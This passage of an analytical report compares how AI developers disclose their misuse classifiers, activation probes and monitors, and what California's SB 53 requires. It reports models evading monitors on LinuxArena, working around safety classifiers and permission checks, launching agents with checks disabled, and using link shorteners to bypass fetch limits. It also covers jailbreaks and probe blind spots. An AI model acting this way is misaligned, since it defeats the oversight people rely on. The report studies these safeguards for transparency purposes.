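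The bounty programme's results may also understate what determined attackers can do. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Jailbreaks do make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers are worried by this gap and expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce the model's abilities less.

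### What Anthropic tested and what it deployed

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, so no user received a refusal because of it. The researchers also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", which could mean that it was live by January 2026 or could describe the experiment. They use almost the same words for the two-stage cascade, which guarded Claude Opus 4 during red-teaming. Live use is plausible, given that the paper presents the system as ready for production, but that reading depends on this one sentence, and the paper gives no launch date or list of products.

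The system cards provide better evidence of what runs on live traffic. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a two-stage defence against cyber misuse. A probe reads Claude's activations on all traffic. Anything it flags goes to a trained language-model classifier, and the outputs of both determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic modelled the approach on constitutional classifiers and links to the newer version.

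Anthropic also explains how it trained the cyber classifiers. It started with examples of harmful exchanges, reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, and kept adding attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because these can enable widespread abuse. The description omits the thresholds, the share of traffic that the probe escalates, and the weights for combining the two verdicts. The research paper gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for a CBRN system on another model, but Anthropic may well have chosen different weights for cyber.

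The description changed slightly in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, where the probe escalates traffic that it flags as "cyber related". In the January paper, Cunningham and colleagues had contrasted their first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's topic filter. The new phrase may be loose wording, but if Anthropic means it literally, its first stage is also a topic filter. Ordinary security work would then reach the second stage too, which would have to process much more traffic.

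### How the cyber and biology safeguards vary by model

Anthropic sets its cyber safeguards model by model. Claude Sonnet 5 is much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gives it safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 has nearly the same blocks as Fable 5, including blocks on dual-use work, but Anthropic lets Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they trigger more often than Opus 5's.

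Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), its safeguards enforce the same cyber policy as Opus 5's and are about as robust as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic has also temporarily widened the safety margin against jailbreaks, which probably means the safeguards block at a lower threshold and stop more legitimate work. In agentic tests without the additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated, which leaves more of them for the classifiers to catch.

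Vetted defenders can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic's trusted access programme for security work. For Opus 5, the programme removes blocks on vulnerability research and bug bounty hunting, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Enterprise customers can also apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed.

Anthropic describes its safeguards for chemical and biological weapons in more general terms. The Fable 5.1 card lists "real-time classifier guards", exemptions from them under access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid responses to new jailbreaks. This list shows that classifiers block such content, but not whether a probe screens it first. A probe is likely, since Cunningham and colleagues developed the design in their January paper for CBRN content. Even so, the published evidence for a live probe is stronger for cybersecurity than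 for CBRN.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU, is little help in predicting which safeguards a particular model will have. The framework sorts cyber capability into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It still chose to block dual-use cyber work on the public version because the model is approaching Tier 2, and an outsider could not have inferred those blocks from the tier alone.

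### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two products have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software.

In its card for the pair, Anthropic (2026) lists the new classifiers on Fable 5, which detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and work on developing frontier AI. These add to the ASL-3 classifiers for harmful chemical and biological content that Anthropic already used on its recent frontier models. Fable 5 therefore has two layers of classifiers for biology, an older one for weapons and a newer, broader one for advanced research that could help a laboratory or an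 attacker.

What a user sees after one of the new classifiers triggers depends on the product:

- In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request goes to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and the app tells the user which model handled it.
- In the Messages API, the system blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can write their own fallback or opt in to an automatic one.
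- In some other Claude interfaces, the fallback to Opus is automatic, customers can't turn it off, and the system records an event each time.

The 5.1 versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic relaxes the life-science safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September it planned to relax the cyber safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to all Claude Enterprise customers, so many more organisations than the vetted ones can use its abilities, though for a narrower purpose.

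The card is unclear about which safeguards remain on Mythos 5.1. In one place, Anthropic describes it as the same model with "more permissive safeguards", and in another as a model with no safeguards. The second description probably refers to the version Anthropic used for evaluations. The version for vetted customers presumably keeps some blocks.

Fable 5's broader classifiers also triggered far more often than the system in the January paper. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, put the rate at something like 5% of ordinary queries, about a hundred times the 0.05% from the shadow deployment. The comparison is rough, since the newer classifiers cover more domains and reject much legitimate research on purpose, but it shows that one Claude model's flag rate is a poor guide to another's. His later commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5's classifiers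 trigger 85% less often than Fable's. Together, the two figures would put Opus 5's rate somewhat under 1%.

### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic applied without telling the user. Software developer Simon Willison preserved the original passage on his blog (Willison, *10th June 2026*). When a request concerned frontier AI development, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective instead of handing the request to another model. It would do this by changing the prompt, by using steering vectors (which adjust a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or by retraining a small part of the model's weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

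Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally disclosed the hidden safeguard, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had caused it. A developer can therefore describe its safeguards fully in public without telling users when one affects their requests. Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

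The changelog entry is a better record than anything in OpenAI's logs for GPT-5.6 and Astra, because it documents a change to a deployed safeguard. But Anthropic also rewrote the passage, so outside copies such as Willison's are now the easiest way to read the original. The revised card keeps some details of the earlier version as context for its discussion of model welfare.

### Who falls outside the safeguards

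Classifiers can read each exchange as it happens without stored conversations, but reviewing several conversations together requires storing them. According to Mowshowitz, customers could use Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Many companies in finance, health care and law want zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in which the data needed to detect misuse stays in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, on its own platform and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

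Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that the use of stolen customer credentials is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Its after-the-fact review is therefore probably weaker for these customers in the meantime. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how many customers qualify.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in its August 2026 Risk Report. Its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Risk Reports appear every three to six months and assess all of Anthropic's models together, whereas a card covers only one release. The May 2025 safeguards report had mentioned that some users were exempt, and may have meant contractors,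 but readers could not have told from it how many chats the exemption would cover.

### Risk Reports and monitoring inside the company

A long appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own use of Claude. It separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action in advance, such as sandboxes, reviews of proposed code changes and blocking classifiers. In August, the after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover some employees and some use of sensitive computing clusters. By the end of that month, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

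The Fable 5.1 card names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that does the main part of this monitoring. Anthropic had recently substituted it for the weaker Opus 4.6. The card also shows how often the monitor fails on LinuxArena, a benchmark in which a model tries to complete a hidden task without detection. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason before acting and in 22% when it could not. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded in 15% of attempts in both settings against the older monitor. Mythos 5.1 therefore did about as well against the new monitor as Mythos Preview had against the old one when it could reason first, and better when it could not.

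These rates come from tests designed to find Mythos 5.1's best performance at evasion. In internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

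Since October, Anthropic has also published findings from this kind of observation outside its cards and Risk Reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gives less detail than it otherwise would to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

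Anthropic also redacts parts of its Risk Reports. In the public version of the February 2026 report, one appendix is blacked out entirely, including its title. For its pilot report the year before, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. When METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it also had access to passages missing from a public report and to a supplement that Anthropic has not published.

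Even redacted, the Risk Reports contain admissions that Anthropic did not have to make. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the series at first but came to value the August report because Anthropic volunteered alarming information in it. His view depends on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst information, which the public cannot check.

### Scoring the disclosures

The table below shows which of the eight facts Anthropic discloses about each of four safeguards that act on customers' traffic. "Partly" means the same as in the OpenAI table.

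| Fact | Trained refusal | Chemical and biological classifiers | Cyber probe and classifier | AI-development classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Domains covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Products and users covered | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Trigger and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Action taken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
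| Measured performance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share of the work done | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic fully discloses 17 of the 32 facts, partly discloses 11 and withholds 4. Its proportion of full disclosures is almost the same as OpenAI's, but the two tables cover different safeguards, so the totals don't show which company discloses more. For instance, OpenAI's table includes account enforcement, which lowered OpenAI's proportion.

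OpenAI publishes recall for the misuse monitor around its GPT-5.6 models, but almost nothing numerical about how the parts fit together. For the system in the January paper, Anthropic publishes the formula that combines the detectors, the share of traffic that reaches the second stage and the final flag rate. Those numbers describe Sonnet 4.5, so the chemical and biological classifiers on newer models are rated only "partly". The AI-development classifiers are rated "partly" for performance based on the 0.03% estimate, which applied to the version that Anthropic withdrew.

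The disclosures about Fable and Mythos come closest to filling the bottom row, because they let readers compare one model with and without its blocks. On cyber benchmarks, the blocks reduce Fable 5.1's scores to roughly those of Opus 4.8. But nobody in those runs was trying to get past the classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each layer would stop in a real attack.

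## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers disclose?

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has published detailed research on activation probes but much less about the probes in its products. The research is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., January 2026). Google describes its deployed safeguards in model cards and longer safety reports. Comparing the paper with these documents shows whether someone who read only the model cards and safety reports would know that Gemini has probes.

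### Why probes fail on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The probes do not check the model's answers. The researchers trained them on short examples, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases. They therefore tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or in the middle of huge amounts of ordinary code.

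An attention probe, a design from earlier research, missed 88% of these long attacks. This kind of probe scores how harmful each token looks, then averages the scores, giving more weight to the tokens it rates as important. Enough harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful one, though it takes more of them than in a simple average. If one token scores 10 and has 1,000 times the weight of each of the others, which all score 0, the average is about 5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.01 in one of 900,000. The researchers write that this weighting causes overtriggering on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks.

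Their remedy, MultiMax, drops the averaging. A MultiMax probe has several heads, which score the tokens separately, and it keeps only the highest value that each head finds:

score = (highest value from head 1) + … + (highest value from head H)

With one head, the score in the example is 10 however long the prompt is. But this method produces more false alarms, because any one of the tokens in a prompt with 900,000 harmless tokens could score as harmful. The researchers therefore chose a compromise for their later experiments, which takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

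| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest run of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

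Training on long prompts also fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. None of the probes performs well on the disguised attacks in the last column, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked each harmful request into a story. The selected probe also missed 26% of conversations that start innocently and become harmful over several turns.

The paper's headline error rate for this probe, 2.64%, barely reflects these misses because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are very rare, but it means a probe can have a low error rate and still miss many attacks.

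A language model catches more of the disguised attacks than a probe, but the researchers estimate that it costs over 10,000 times as much. Their two-threshold cascade, described earlier, had a lower error rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This result probably came from a different setting than the 8% one mentioned earlier, which had the lowest error rate. If every call to Flash costs about the same, one-fiftieth of the cost means sending about 2% of prompts to Flash, while sending 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone. Flash also worked better as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders can't assume that a developer uses its strongest model for that stage.

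### What the paper leaves out about the deployed probes

Beyond the statement, quoted earlier, that their findings informed the probes in Gemini, Kramár and colleagues disclose that these probes run in "user-facing instances" and target cyberattack misuse. They leave out most of the other facts an outsider would need:

- Architecture: the paper's three best designs performed about equally well, so the results don't reveal which one Google chose, if it chose any of them unchanged.
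- Threshold: the researchers explain how they set thresholds for their experiments, but Google may have set the deployed one differently.
- Products: "user-facing instances" could mean the Gemini app, the API, Google Search or all three.
- Action: a flag could block the prompt or merely leave a record.
- Second stage: Google may run the probes alone or as part of a cascade.

At the threshold used in the paper, the selected probe flags about 12 of every 1,000 harmless long prompts, which is probably too many for a company to block outright. Google therefore likely uses either a second check or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold would miss more attacks. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic name the model their system guarded and report its flag rate on real traffic.

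### What Google's official reports disclose

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* came out in November 2025, two months before the paper. Only about one of its 25 pages describes safeguards against misuse, and it doesn't mention activation probes. Google writes that its guardrails "may include query filters that guide the model's responses to certain inputs", along with fine-tuning and the "filtering and processing of inputs". The word "may" leaves open whether any particular filter runs on Gemini 3 Pro. A "query filter" could be a probe, a classifier or a list of banned words.

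This report does not mention the probes, but it may have been accurate at the time. The January paper describes their deployment as recent, so Google may have added them after November.

Google is clearer about what it wants to block. It counts an answer as a violation if it gives concrete help with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. The model may therefore analyse publicly known exploits or discuss common ways to disguise code. A security researcher can tell from these rules roughly what to expect, but not which layer enforces them.

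Google also assesses that its cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk posed" by the model. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes a useful standard for such statements, which is that an outsider should be able to trace the path from measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the risk that remains. Google's statement doesn't meet this standard. The report mentions continual internal and external red-teaming of the mitigations but gives no results, so readers can't tell how large the reduction is.

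Google doesn't publish reports in this much detail for every model. A spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the company would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it gave only a quick summary of its frontier safety tests, according to Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. If Google adds a safeguard between major reports, it can therefore take months to publish the details.

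### What changed with Gemini 4 Argon

Google disclosed far more about Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship it announced on September 30, 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long. Google had found that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the critical capability levels in its framework, but it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the first such level for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google says the report is longer because capabilities are advancing quickly.

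The Argon report does mention probes. According to Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, Google lists these safeguards that act while the model is running:

- prompted classifiers, which are language models with instructions to label content, and fine-tuned versions of them
- "introspection probes", presumably Google's name for activation probes
- regular expressions and YARA rules, which search text for fixed patterns (security analysts use YARA rules to recognise malware)
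- embedding classifiers, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then label it
- chain-of-thought monitors

Google's list covers a wider range of detectors than OpenAI or Anthropic describes for a single model. Pattern searches are fast and predictable, but an attacker can often evade them by rewording a request. The list does not show whether Google uses them widely or only to catch known attacks.

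Mowshowitz found the details vague and attributes this to trade secrets. Judging by its table of contents, the report discloses more about how well the safeguards perform than about how Google built them. It describes these safeguards in one or two pages and has eight pages of tests of its misuse safeguards. The tests measure how much harmful content the safeguards catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks, with separate results for cyberattacks and for weapons.

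Google opened Argon to subscribers and developers on October 13. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), posted that day, sets out the company's approach. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on the launch, describes three layers that act against jailbreaks in real time. Google analyses the request and the context of the conversation, uses "internal components" to detect harmful inputs that look innocent, and monitors the model's reasoning so that it can cut off a conversation that turns harmful. The internal components are probably the probes, since probes read the model's internal activations. If so, a customer who read only a news story would have been unlikely to recognise them.

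Trusted access changes the safeguards more at Google than at OpenAI. Google gives its internal teams and the vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program a version of Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). OpenAI still blocks vetted users' requests in the highest-risk categories. The difference may be smaller if "guardrails" covers only the blocking classifiers, since Google could still be monitoring those accounts.

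Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon on October 29, giving access at first to a subset of cyber defenders. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that its safeguards build on Argon's. During coding work with Google's own teams, alerts about serious behaviour that conflicted with instructions fell by almost 80% compared with Argon. This suggests that Carbon behaves better, but a monitor that missed more would also produce fewer alerts, and the percentage doesn't show how common the alerts were with Argon.

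Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists when each card was published or last updated, but not what changed. Argon's entry is dated October 13, the day of the public launch. The October and November entries include no card for Carbon, so a reader looking for information about its safeguards has to start from Argon's documents without knowing whether they still apply.

### Monitors for Gemini's own actions

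Google is more specific about safeguards that protect users than about those that restrict them. Even the short section in the Gemini 3 Pro report names several defences against prompt injection, including dedicated classifiers, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* uses one example task to show how Gemini's layers of safeguards work. A user asks Gemini to find out why an electricity bill is so high. Working inside an isolated virtual machine, Gemini reads old emails, opens the utility company's website and writes code to analyse the data. Classifiers scan each email and web page for hidden instructions before the part of the system that plans the task sees them. Fixed rules outside the model limit which web addresses Gemini can contact, so a hidden instruction that gets past the classifiers still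 can't easily make Gemini send the user's data to an attacker.

A component called Policy Guardian inspects Gemini's commands, scripts and file changes before they run. It uses simple rules to check some of these quickly and a language model to vet others, a kind of cascade. Another component, the Action Safety Agent, evaluates proposed actions and asks the user to confirm high-impact ones. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra, by contrast, doesn't approve steps in advance. Checking each action first is safer if the check is accurate, but it can slow the agent down, and Google's use of a fast route suggests that speed was a concern.

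Google also monitors Argon for misalignment. Its monitors read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop execution or alert a dedicated response team. Google says it avoids training Argon directly against these monitors so that the model's reasoning stays useful for monitoring. But Mowshowitz notes that Argon can already often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

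### Scoring Google's disclosures

The table applies the eight facts to Google's misuse detectors. "Partly" has the same meaning as in the earlier tables. The Argon column is based on Mowshowitz's summary and press accounts of Google's announcements.

| Fact | Gemini 3 Pro report | Probes paper | Argon, as summarised by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Type | Partly | Yes | Yes |
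| Domains covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Products and users covered | No | Partly | Partly |
| Trigger and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Action taken | Partly | No | Partly |
| Measured performance | No | Partly | Partly |
| Share of the work done | No | No | No |

The full Argon report has eight pages of test results, so it may deserve better marks in the last two rows. The probes paper gets "partly" for performance because its figures come from experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from the deployed probes. A reader of both the paper and the Gemini 3 Pro report would still not learn what happens to a prompt after a probe flags it.

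### Meta and xAI

Meta's disclosures have changed quickly. In 2025, Fortune reported that safety experts had criticised the model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Muse Spark, a later model, Meta published a separate Safety & Preparedness Report. Samadi examines this report alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards and Google's documents for Gemini 3 Pro, so Meta now produces the same kind of document as its main competitors.

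xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed itself to "implementing safeguards" in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A month later, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it described "measures to refuse requests that may lead to foreseeable harm" and others to stop adversarial requests from getting around its safeguards. The wording about refusal could describe the model's training, a filter in front of the model or both. xAI adds that its mitigations "curtail a majority of the risk", which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The company was also exploring additional safeguards for future models.

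xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, assesses the model's behaviour in two areas, malicious use and loss of control. It also tests dual-use capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Such tests are useful for judging a model, but they are weak evidence about the composition of its safety stack. If a system refuses 95% of harmful requests, the model may have refused them all itself, or a filter may have caught half of them first. The two systems would fail differently: rewording a request might get it past the model's training but not past the filter, or the other way round.

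### When anyone can host the model

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The French developer Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have done the same with many of their models. A developer's account of its safeguards covers only part of how these models are used.

Trained refusal is the only safety layer contained in a model's weights, and fine-tuning may undo even that. The other layers are separate software that runs on a server, so whoever hosts the model chooses them. The host may be the developer, a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon that sells access to many developers' models, a small start-up, or a person running a private copy on a powerful home computer, who has no account that can be banned.

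Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of harmful requests to an open model go through the developer's own application, which catches 90% of them. Another 30% go through a cloud company that catches half, and the remaining 10% go to private copies with no safeguards. The safeguards then catch 54% + 15% + 0%, or 69%, of all harmful requests, although the developer could truthfully report 90% for its own application. Even 69% would be too optimistic as a forecast, because attackers would move to the private copies.

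Hosts can build strong safeguard stacks, but they have to do the work themselves. A host with the weights can read the model's activations and use them to train its own probes, which a customer of a closed model can't do through an ordinary API. It can also download a ready-made classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard. However, the host may have changed the model. A governance expert quoted by Fortune warned that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model, so the refusal rates in a developer's model card may not hold for the version a host offers.

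The filters protecting an open model therefore depend on who hosts it. The developer's model card can describe the refusals trained into the original weights. Information about classifiers, monitors, thresholds and account bans has to come from the company that runs the server, which may have had no part in building the model.

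## What do US state laws require developers to publish about safeguards?

US state laws on frontier AI require disclosures from the company that trains a model. A cloud company or start-up that only hosts someone else's open model doesn't have to disclose anything under these laws, even though it chooses the filters. The first of these laws was California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

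*California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full as an unofficial copy, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Filters against everyday scams therefore fall outside the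 law. Many of the cyber safeguards described in earlier sections probably do too, because they stop people from using a model as a hacking assistant, while the definition covers attacks the model conducts largely by itself.

### Four documents and their readers

SB 53 requires four kinds of document, and none of them has to name a classifier, monitor or probe.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who reads it | Closest wording to a duty to describe safeguards |
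|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone | How the developer approaches "applying mitigations" |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | Anyone | "Other steps taken" to fulfil the framework |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | State officials who need to know | A summary of any risk assessment |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | State officials, and others they choose to inform | A "short and plain statement" of the incident |

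The framework must cover ten topics, three of which bear directly on deployed safeguards: applying mitigations, reviewing before deployment whether they are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well they work. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so it can comply by explaining how it chooses safeguards without listing any. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, discussed earlier, shows how little information such a document may contain about a particular model. A developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

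Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took to fulfil their own framework. The last item is the most likely to cover safeguards. If a company's framework calls for safeguards at a certain level of capability, the report should summarise the steps taken to install them, but a company with a vaguer framework has less to summarise.

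Changing a model's safeguards after launch probably doesn't require a new report. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, so replacing a classifier while keeping the same model weights would not obviously count as modifying the model. On this reading, Anthropic could have replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard without publishing anything new under this part of the law.

Developers send the internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These cover assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The summaries could describe the monitors that watch a company's internal agents, but SB 53 doesn't require this, and the public wouldn't see the description.

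Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If an attacker gets past every classifier and obtains instructions for a biological weapon, that doesn't count as a critical safety incident unless harm follows. The definition does include one kind of safeguard failure that doesn't require injury, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even then, the developer doesn't have to identify the monitor that failed. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other government bodies.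 From 2027 the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 where this is necessary for one of five purposes:

- to protect its trade secrets
- to protect its cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
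- to comply with federal or state law

SB 53 requires the published version to describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer can shorten an explanation that would itself reveal the secret. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law has no procedure for a state official to inspect that information, although the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

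This redaction rule has limited effect on safeguards because it covers only what a company removes from a document, and the transparency report needs only summaries. If the law never required the details that OpenAI left out of its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI didn't have to mark the gaps, justify them or keep a fuller version for the state. By contrast, readers of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report could at least see that the company had blacked out a whole appendix. Under SB 53, a developer that wants to keep its classifiers secret will usually find it easier to write a short summary than to redact a detailed one.

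### False statements and the liability argument

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans probably cover blog posts and research papers, because they aren't limited to the documents the law requires. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

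The ban could apply to a company that knowingly advertises the recall of its cascade's second stage as the recall of the whole system. That statement is false, and it may well be material if the cascade screens for biological weapons. Publishing no recall figure would not violate the ban.

A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

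These penalties give developers a reason to be vague. A company that writes "an output classifier screens every API response" risks a violation whenever an outage or a customer exemption makes the sentence untrue. It could avoid almost all of that risk by writing "we apply layered mitigations proportionate to the risk" instead. The risk also grows with the number of specific claims, so a cautious lawyer would cut most of them. If a document makes 20 such claims and each has an independent 2% chance of becoming false (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

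One reply is that the good-faith exemption covers honest mistakes, so a developer that tests its system properly and dates its results has little to fear from publishing them. Vague language also carries some risk, because a statement can be misleading even if every word is defensible. The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, though they may worry more about the publicity. Without a penalty for false statements, readers would also have less reason to believe the details companies publish.

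The liability argument is stronger for frameworks than for system cards. The good-faith exemption covers statements but not failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate violation. A precise promise in a framework therefore carries more legal risk than a precise description in a card. So far, the cards don't suggest that liability has stopped developers from publishing details. OpenAI published its recall table in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. Google published its vaguely worded Gemini 3 Pro report before the law took effect and its much longer Argon report afterwards. Rising capabilities could also account for the difference, so these examples can't isolate the law's effect, but they do show that companies can publish details despite liability and that vagueness can have other causes.

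Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims about a classifier, but whistleblowers make false statements riskier. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their company to the Attorney General and have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. Engineers who maintain biological-weapons classifiers would probably qualify.

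### Testing the law on GPT-5.6

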